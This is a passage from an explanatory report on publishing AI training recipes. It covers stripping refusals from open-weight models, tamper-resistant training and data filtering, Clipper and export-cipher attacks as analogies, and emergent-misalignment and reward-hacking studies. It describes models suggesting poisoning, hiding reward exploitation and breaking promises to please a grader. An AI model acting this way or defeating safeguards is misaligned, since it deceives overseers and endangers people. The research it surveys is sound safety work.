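Publishing the training objective adds almost nothing to an attacker's ability. The DPO formula and software for applying it have been public since 2023, and companies worldwide use them for harmless purposes. A developer that withheld its own version would mainly inconvenience other researchers.

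Publishing examples of refusals also gives attackers little help. They have removed safeguards with ten to a hundred examples of their own, so they gain hardly anything from 86,000 answers that teach a model to refuse. Preference data needs more care, because it pairs each refusal with a rejected answer. If that answer contains accurate instructions for making a weapon, anyone who reads it could misuse it, whether or not they train a model. A developer can withhold such answers and publish the rest.

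Anthropic's two estimates for GLM-5.3 give a rough idea of the value of practical know-how. An experienced team would save about 1,600 chip-hours, or $3,200. Detailed instructions for removing safeguards could presumably provide part of that saving, while a recipe for adding them should provide less because it describes a different task. The estimate excludes skilled labour, however. Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, and for them a ready-made tool or an already altered model would make far more difference than cheaper computing.

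An attacker with a base model could also use the larger part of a post-training recipe, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, to build a capable assistant that never learned to refuse. This is expensive. The nine days of Olmo's first round of post-training account for about $440,000 of the earlier $2.75 million estimate, a hundred times what Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3. An attacker who can download a finished model has little reason to do this, but the recipe adds much more if only the base model is available.

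Access to the model matters most, since nobody can remove safeguards without either the weights or a fine-tuning service. A developer that kept every copy of the model on its own servers could release the training objective, the code and the screened safety data while adding little to an attacker's ability.

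## Controls built into the thing released

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer screen requests or close accounts, so any remaining control has to be in the weights themselves. The American government tried a similar approach with telephones in 1993. It designed a chip that was supposed to give the public strong encryption while still letting the police wiretap calls.

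### How the Clipper chip worked

In his retrospective *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Matt Blaze recalls that the government intended the Clipper chip as a simple replacement for DES chips. Its cipher, Skipjack, was an NSA design with an 80-bit key, which gave it about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. In return for the stronger cipher, users had to accept key escrow, in which the government kept a copy of a key to every chip.

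Each chip had a serial number and its own unit key, $u$. The government split this key into two parts such that $u = u_1 \oplus u_2$. NIST held one part and the Treasury Department the other, and neither part alone revealed anything about $u$. A protected call then involved four steps:

1. The two telephones agreed on a session key, which they used only for that call.
2. The caller's chip encrypted the session key with its unit key. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, and encrypted the whole package with a family key that all Clipper chips shared. The result was the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which was 128 bits long.
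3. The other chip decrypted the LEAF and checked the checksum. If it was wrong, the chip refused to decrypt the call.
4. Police with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number with the family key and collect both parts of the unit key. With these they could recover the session key and then the conversation.

### The 16-bit checksum

A checksum is a short number calculated from other data, so a change in the data usually changes the checksum. Clipper calculated its checksum from the session key and a starting value for the encryption. The receiving chip had to rely on the checksum because, without the caller's unit key, it could not check whether the LEAF contained the real session key.

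Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that a 16-bit checksum was too short. It has only $2^{16}$ (65,536) possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 passes as a valid LEAF. A user could try random strings on their own chip until it accepted one, then send that string instead of the real LEAF. The receiving chip would accept it too, but the police would recover only nonsense.

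With $p = 1/65{,}536$, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives an even chance of success after about 45,000 tries. The average search took about 42 minutes on the prototype Blaze used, a plug-in computer card. That is too long to wait at the start of a phone call, but not before sending an email.

Criminals could already get around Clipper by encrypting their messages with another cipher first, but both sides had to cooperate. With the new method, one person could cheat alone and still talk to anyone with an ordinary Clipper device. This undermined an important part of the government's plan, which was that criminals would use Clipper because everybody else did. They could now use its strong cipher and reach its large network of users without being exposed to the wiretap.

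NIST played this down in a reply that circulated as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), maintaining that key escrow had met its basic design objective and stressing that its use was voluntary. NIST was right that honest users were no less secure than before. A new design could easily have fixed the flaw. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the attack from 42 minutes to about five years, but it would not have given anyone a reason to buy the chip.

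### Why the market rejected it

The US government held a key to every Clipper telephone, which was of no use to the buyer. A company that wanted to protect its calls could look for a telephone without that drawback, and foreign customers had even less reason to let the US government hold their keys. The cipher was classified, so outside experts could not examine it properly. The control also depended on special hardware, while anyone could get the encryption program PGP for free. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper telephones to stimulate the market, but few private customers bought them.

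The cipher was the sound part of the design. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, academic cryptographers soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

The government could not enforce the control built into Clipper because the chip was voluntary and people could use other encryption instead. Enforcing it would have required restricting other encryption as well, a much larger intervention than selling a chip.

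### Export ciphers and their afterlife

Deliberate weakness is a cruder kind of built-in control. In the 1990s, American export rules led companies to sell weaker versions of their software abroad, often with 40-bit keys. The machine from the earlier example, which tests a trillion keys a second, can try all of these in about one second. For RSA, a method that browsers used to send a key to a website, the usual export limit was 512 bits. (RSA keys have to be much longer than ordinary cipher keys, because an attacker can factor a large number instead of trying every key.)

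Visitors to an American website might use either version of a browser, so its server supported both. The government dropped most of these rules in 2000, but the weak options stayed in the software. Removing them could cut off visitors with old browsers, and keeping them seemed harmless because modern browsers never requested them.

In March 2015, researchers from Inria, Microsoft Research and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK. The attacker needs control of part of the network, such as the wifi in a café. When a browser requests normal RSA, the attacker changes the request to the export version, and the server sends a 512-bit key. The browser should reject a weak key that it didn't request, but several major browsers had a bug that made them accept it. Factoring the key took less than a day and cost about $100 in rented computing. Many servers kept using the same weak key for a long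 time, so the attacker could reuse the result.

Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the web and found that 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply an export key. Among the million most popular domains, the share was 9.6%. The NSA's website was also vulnerable. These percentages overstate the danger somewhat, because the attack also required a browser with the bug.

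Two months later David Adrian and colleagues announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, a method that lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so a browser could implement it correctly and still be vulnerable. The flaw affected about 8.4% of the million most popular domains. Most of the computation needed to break a Diffie–Hellman exchange depends only on a large prime number that the server chooses, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of preparation for that prime, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute. This let them attack connections to roughly 7% of the top million sites.

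Export ciphers were kept weak so that American agencies could read foreign messages, but the weakness was the same for every eavesdropper and every message. Fifteen years later, it exposed Americans to anyone with $100 and control of a wifi router.

### Training that anticipates an attack

Ordinary safety training makes a model refuse with its present weights and takes no account of what happens when somebody changes them. Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare for those changes. One method, TAR, simulates attacks during training. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. In simplified form, the training minimises

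$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\left[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after an attack $a$ from a set $A$ of simulated attacks. $L_{\text{useful}}$ is high when the model does badly at ordinary tasks, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is high when the attacked copy gives harmful answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

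The method is vulnerable because it prepares the model only for attacks like those in $A$. These have to be short because the developer must run a great many of them, while an attacker runs only one and can continue it for as long as necessary. A large $\lambda$ can also make the model worse at everything else.

Both problems appear in TamperBench, the tests in which Hossain and colleagues found a successful attack on all 21 open-weight models. They also applied seven published defences to three models with 8 billion weights each. Four of the defences hardly changed the average harmfulness of two of the models after malicious attacks. Two others badly damaged the Llama models, whose scores on the general knowledge test fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. The questions have up to ten possible answers, so guessing would score about the same. Even then, the attacked models averaged at least 0.70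 for harmfulness.

TAR did slightly better. In the version its developers released, the worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than for the undefended model, but the knowledge score was about 0.18 instead of 0.45. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Someone who wants a capable model would be unlikely to choose this one, whether or not they intend harm.

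The defences were more useful against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version they tuned in this way still scored at least 0.82. Such defences may therefore help a company whose training data contain a few accidental bad examples, but they will not stop somebody who is trying to remove the safeguards.

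Developers have tended to overestimate their defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers put the figure at several hundred for the best defences.

Raising the cost of an attack also helps less than one might expect. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a person who has altered a model can share the altered version with everyone else. If a defence had made it ten times as expensive to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, the first attacker would have paid about $44,000 and later attackers would have paid nothing. The framework, co-written by staff at Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, acknowledges the same weakness in labels that mark text or images as AI-generated, since users can remove any label that depends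 on the weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data without the documents they had identified as related to biological threats.

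Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and approved any document with fewer than two of them. This approved more than 90% of the documents. A small language model then judged which of the rest were really about the unwanted subjects. The process took a day and a half on 80 chips, or about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour, and used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

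O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model does not see the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge was not noticeably worse.

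They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on biology texts related to the threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not affect them either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival defence. This matters for users such as the hospital in the earlier example.

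The attack still took only 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at the same price, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost. They expect the training material to be the main obstacle. The attack used 24,453 specialised documents, and the WMDP datasets and tests had cost their creators more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect, although nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

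### Why knowledge is harder to restore

Training on a few examples is enough to undo a model's general tendency to refuse, and the explanations it refused to give are still in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around intact abilities.

Knowledge consists of many separate facts, and learning one doesn't supply the others. If a model wasn't trained on any material about a laboratory technique, the attacker has to find a good description and train the model on it, then do the same for the next technique. A person who already has all this material has less need of the model.

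Restoring most of the knowledge may not be enough, either. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and a retrained model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all 20 right is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Someone without expertise would not know which steps were wrong.

Filtering works poorly against general tendencies, as the same reasoning would suggest. Other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing particular documents doesn't prevent a model from being rude or obliging because neither requires precise knowledge. Filtering therefore can't replace training a model to refuse.

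Teaching the model falsehoods worked no better than leaving it ignorant. The researchers had Claude rewrite the biology documents with wrong information and added the false versions to the training data. The models were slightly slower to learn the real facts later, but their scores on the threat questions often rose, perhaps because they had become more familiar with the subject.

### When the user supplies the knowledge

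Filtering fails most clearly when the missing information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could use the facts in the abstract, even though they lacked that knowledge themselves. Many current systems can search the web, so they could find such passages without a user supplying them.

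Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, made it harder for the models to use the abstracts. Combining it with filtering worked best overall against the attacks. But no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

The researchers point out that if a search tool can find the information, the user could have found it too. This is reassuring when the task is to look up a single fact, but less so when the hard part of a long project is finding the right 50 papers and working out how they fit together. The experiment did not test that kind of project. The models were also small and trained on 550 billion tokens, a tenth of the amount in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, so a larger model might work out more of what the filter had removed.

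This weakness could be useful for hosted models. A company could leave sensitive biology out of a model by default and connect the model to a database of that material only for vetted researchers. With open weights, anyone who had a copy of the database could connect it to the model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar with a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from part of the training data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data, which the model sees between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming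 tasks.

The company then compared the released model with a version that had kept the material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version with the material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two other open-weight models took the same test, with the earlier Kimi K3 scoring 33.3% and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 85.7%.

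The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. It achieved less than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, probably for three reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original pretraining. Breaking into a program also uses many of the same skills as debugging one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. Finally, the test supplied the source code and a hint, which put much of the necessary information in the prompt.

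Restoring a model's lost ability to attack software may also be easier than restoring its knowledge of biology. An attacker who wants to teach a model about pathogens needs good documents, and checking the model's answers takes an expert or a laboratory. A computer can check whether an attack on a program has worked, so a model can learn from its own attempts. The 81% is the model's score as released, and a buyer or a criminal with enough chips can train the model further.

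According to Maier, Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, and it considered the model weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on simulated computer networks roughly supports this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the model level with one that Anthropic had released in June, about five months before the Kimi weights came out. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Moonshot kept to its rule, but the rule sets no fixed limit on what an open-weight model may be able to do, because the permitted level rises whenever a closed model improves.

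The published comparison is still valuable. Few developers train a model both with and without the dangerous material and report both scores. Without the 90.5% figure, readers might have thought that removing the material had a much larger effect.

### A back door and a missing ability

Clipper's failure has only limited relevance to models, because the two controls affect users differently. A working Clipper chip let a third party listen to its owner, who gained nothing in return. A hospital loses nothing if its model lacks information on how to make a pathogen more infectious, so it has no reason to look for another model. Buyers might well accept models with gaps of this kind.

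Users are less likely to accept a built-in control when they have honest reasons to want the missing ability. Vaccine researchers need some of the biology that a filter would remove, and security teams look for the same flaws as criminals do. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, but each cut in its model's hacking ability makes the model less useful for that. A security team that wants more of that ability can download DeepSeek's model, just as companies in 1994 could use PGP.

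Leaving knowledge out of a model is safer for its users than either of the older controls. Key escrow required a store of keys that a thief or a corrupt official could misuse, and the export ciphers left a weakness that anyone could exploit. A model that lacks some knowledge contains no key to steal, and the gap doesn't help strangers attack its users, so FREAK has no real counterpart here. This would change if a developer trained a secret password into open weights to unlock dangerous abilities for approved users. Anyone could then experiment on a copy of the control, as Blaze did with Clipper.

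A failed control on a model may do more damage than one on a cipher. When someone defeated Clipper's LEAF, the police lost a wiretap they might never have needed, and the cipher continued to protect everybody else. A defeated safeguard on a model mainly endangers people other than the one who defeated it. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence that the control works before using it to justify a release.

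Such evidence is easier to provide for filtered data than it was for Clipper's classified cipher. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, their filtered training data and their filter, so others can repeat the attacks and search the data for anything the filter missed. They withheld only the documents they had removed, the ones an attacker would want. This precaution is sensible but limited, because people can also use a published filter to find the material it was built to remove.

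Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

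## What open recipes have given alignment research

When a developer doesn't explain what it removed from its training data or how it taught a model to refuse, outsiders can't check whether the method worked. People who favour publishing recipes argue that outsiders would find problems the developer missed, as cryptographers did with several candidates for the AES encryption standard, and that models would become safer sooner. This argument holds only if outsiders need the recipe to find the problems and developers act on those findings.

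The access researchers need depends on their question. With an account on a hosted model, they can study its answers and sometimes pay to fine-tune it. With the weights, they can also examine and change the model's internal processing, and save copies at any point during fine-tuning. They also need the data and the rest of the recipe to find out which of the developer's training examples caused a behaviour and to repeat the training without those examples.

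### Emergent misalignment

A surprising recent finding about alignment began with a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit, fine-tuned the model on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data marked the code as unsafe. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about her husband, for example, it suggested poisoning him. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

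The fine-tuned model gave far more malicious answers to innocent questions than models trained to stop refusing did, but it still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so the effect is different from safeguard removal.

The model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions, but only 5.9% of the time on a larger set. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team chose the eight questions after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting, so the lower figure is fairer. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave malicious answers, and the team did not see the effect in models trained on secure code.

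Other groups could check the finding because the method was simple and the code examples were public. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the same data made four large models less aligned, two hosted by OpenAI and two open-weight models from Alibaba. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports instead of the code. According to Quanta Magazine, their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were more coherent.

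The effect also appears in small open models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which originally gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned.

The original code examples misalign small models less reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two runs for each. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Bad advice may work better on small models partly because it is closer to the test questions. The Olmo model gave the most misaligned answers to questions about safety and harm, which resemble its training data more than the other questions do.

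Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of these effects changed substantially when a different judge scored the same answers. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that many narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when asked the same question again, while the leading commercial models rarely do. Findings from the fine-tuned models may not apply to the models that people use.

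### What the weights make possible

OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o's weights, so they could look for a cause inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

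Outsiders can't repeat this on GPT-4o, but they can do similar work on open-weight models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a comparable pattern from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Finding the pattern at that stage is better evidence that the persona predates the fine-tuning than finding it in a model that is already misaligned.

Open weights have also let outsiders question how easy the problem is to repair. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly quick recovery in its own models, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths were matched, the models could be made misaligned again and again.

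Schreiber and Goldstein's practical advice also depended on having the weights. They saved a copy of each open model every five training steps and found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. Stopping early kept 93% of the new skill on average. They couldn't get intermediate copies of GPT-4o from OpenAI's service, so they had to train it more gently instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment. A hosted service was therefore enough to discover and reduce the effect, but not to see when it began.

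### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

The strongest case for publishing a full recipe comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. It examined a version of Ai2's preference data with about 260,000 pairs of answers. Preference training on these pairs improved models' general performance but made them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose that training maximises a reward $r$ while penalising departures from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible result is then

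$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $x$ is a request, $y$ is an answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and one answer earns 1 point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The reward is a single number, so it combines everything that the preferred answers tend to have in common. If they are often clearer and also more willing to play along with a fictional story, training strengthens both tendencies.

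Goodfire found requests in the preference data that set a crime in an imaginary world, where the preferred answer went along with the story and the rejected one refused. *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that Goodfire's method predicted before training which behaviours would become stronger or weaker, accounting for about 90% of the variation. When the researchers corrected for these examples, the model kept most of its improvement without becoming less safe.

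Models trained on the data also learned to invent links when discussing sensitive topics. Other effects were so specific that few people would have thought to test for them. Models learned to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, and to write enthusiastic fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish. Goodfire could only partly correct the invented links and the flattery. It sells software based on the method, so it has a reason to present the results favourably. But the pairs are public, and Ai2 promoted the study even though it exposed faults in Ai2's own data.

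Another Goodfire study, *Probe based data attribution*, looked at harmful compliance that the earlier OLMo 2 learned in preference training. Removing the examples suspected of causing it reduced it by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those examples reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were reversed.

Having the data doesn't guarantee an answer, though. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes tests of many filtering methods on Olmo. None did better than removing examples at random for most behaviours. In one case, the researchers removed 10% of the examples to stop the model telling users that their feelings were valid. The model still said so as often as before, although fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained the relevant words.

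*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that researchers can struggle to reproduce a model's behavior when they have only its weights. It measures how well a model detects interference with its internal processing, as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. For Ai2's Olmo 3.1, the score rose from −11.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% after preference training. The researchers repeated the preference training with 5,000 of Ai2's published examples and got 5.8% in one run. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 scored 38.2%, but their best attempt to reproduce that score from its base model reached only 4.6%. They suspect that Google used training stages or data they could not replicate.

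### When the recipe stays private

A private recipe can also make a result hard to check. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in its training environments became misaligned in unrelated situations. A team at the UK AI Security Institute wanted to study why, but had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training.

Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They chose Olmo 3 because Ai2 had published every training stage, which let them start from the right point without pretraining a model. In one version, they trained models on about 70,000 invented documents describing ways to cheat, then applied reinforcement learning on coding problems where the cheats worked. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but OpenAI's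 two gpt-oss models did not.

The misalignment was inconsistent. Overall rates for the Olmo models ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, and much of the misalignment came from a single test about framing a colleague. Claude may simply differ from Olmo, or Anthropic's training environments may have mattered, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing more of Anthropic's training recipe.

A company can sometimes publish a substitute for a model it keeps private. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open version of the model with its datasets, so others can test their own investigation methods without access to Claude.

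### The o3 study

Private access can replace publication for some research. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. They asked whether a model learns to do what its developer intends or whatever will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The two usually coincide, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

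The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented memos, news articles and similar documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
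|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader far more closely. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either version of the documents than before, so the documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than looking at any single rate. The team also tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. In a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

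Researchers could not have answered this question about o3 from any published recipe. A finding about a major commercial model is arguably more useful than the same finding about Olmo, which far fewer people use. But OpenAI decided who could see the checkpoints, so outsiders can't repeat the o3 measurements, only the work on gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public. OpenAI did agree to publish an unflattering result, but outsiders can't know which studies it turned down.

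### Whether models became safer

Nobody has measured how much publishing recipes has made models safer. The studies above count findings, which prevent harm only if developers use them.

Emergent misalignment comes closest to showing the whole process, from a published finding to a safer product. Truthful AI reported it in February 2025, and by June OpenAI had reproduced it, found a possible warning sign and tested a fix. But we can't tell from this whether OpenAI changed its products, or how soon its staff would have noticed the effect themselves. Truthful AI's report also described an experiment on a closed model rather than a recipe for training an assistant, so the case supports open research in general more than open recipes. Goodfire did use an open recipe to make models safer, but those models were experimental copies.

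A proper test would compare developers who used a published safety recipe with similar developers who did not, and count the harm their models caused. This would be difficult because the two groups would also differ in money, skill and customers. Companies that hide their own recipes usually also hide which published methods they borrowed, which makes the comparison harder still.

### Public alignment, private capabilities

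Some people would publish alignment methods while keeping secret whatever makes models more capable. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* applies this idea to governments, which its author expects to take over the most advanced AI projects. The argument has four premises:

1. If any country loses control of a very advanced AI system, every country is in danger.
2. Rival countries will keep building such systems even if their alignment methods are poor.
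3. If one country publishes a better method, its rivals will use it and their systems will be safer.
4. Alignment methods don't help anyone build more capable models, so the country that publishes keeps its lead.

The argument for publishing an alignment method is that rivals would use it too, which would reduce the danger of losing control of AI with almost no downside. Rivals plausibly would use it, since they would also suffer from losing control. However, a training method that makes a model follow its developer's wishes is equally useful to a government that wants to monitor its citizens. The essay treats AI-enabled authoritarianism as one of the main dangers, and publishing such a method could make it worse. Evaluations and tools for finding hidden objectives are less open to this objection.

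The claim that alignment methods bring no advantage is the weakest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training favours answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly for alignment, but it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for.

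Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended the work in a 2023 review of its effects. He argued that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can study harder problems, such as models that mislead the people judging them. He thought that the commercial effect was modest, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He guessed, very roughly, that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

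A critic replied that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Neither could test what would have happened without RLHF, so both were guessing at its effect.

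*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* accepts that RLHF improves both alignment and capability. It argues that methods lie on a spectrum, with evaluations and monitoring tools near the harmless end. For methods that improve both, governments could remove the details that increase capability or, failing that, accept a small loss. This is a reasonable reply, but it concedes that publication has a downside. Removing details also makes a method harder to reproduce. Goodfire's study would have been impossible if Ai2 had withheld the individual preference pairs.

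### Safety research inside companies

Companies don't publish all their safety research, and outsiders can't estimate how much they withhold. Some of the reasons are harmless, since writing a paper takes time and many results are minor. A company may also have good reason to hold back a working attack on its own safeguards.

Commercial interest can also limit what labs publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that "strategic" papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could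 publish anything.

The embargo was not specifically about safety, but Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions claims that the company held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's. If those claims are true, publication favours reassuring results, and counts of published flaws will underestimate the real number. Six months is also a long delay in a field where an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched one of Anthropic's within about five months.

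Companies could share research with each other without publishing it, but they worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025 that focused on models already on the market. He suspects they avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. In December 2024, American agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies less certain about what the law allows.

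### Total research transparency

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a much more radical proposal. Its Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. It would let everyone see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. The weights and customers' data would stay protected.

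A researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued for full transparency on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had just finished a report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, so it could not just ask them to describe their training in detail. The companies could also redact their answers, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss the full material. When those employees could talk to more people, they heard many ideas they had missed. Full transparency would let outsiders look for problems without knowing beforehand what to ask, and make it easier to check whether a company was following the rules.

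Plan A would publish the capability research that *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* wants to keep secret. It would protect the weights, which matter most to an attacker, but let anyone run fine-tuning experiments. Customers have already removed safeguards through hosted fine-tuning services, so the operators would have to control what people do with the resulting models.

The METR researcher acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system, in which outside auditors see material that the public does not, and she is especially keen on placing those auditors inside the companies.

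## What misuse has followed the removal of safeguards

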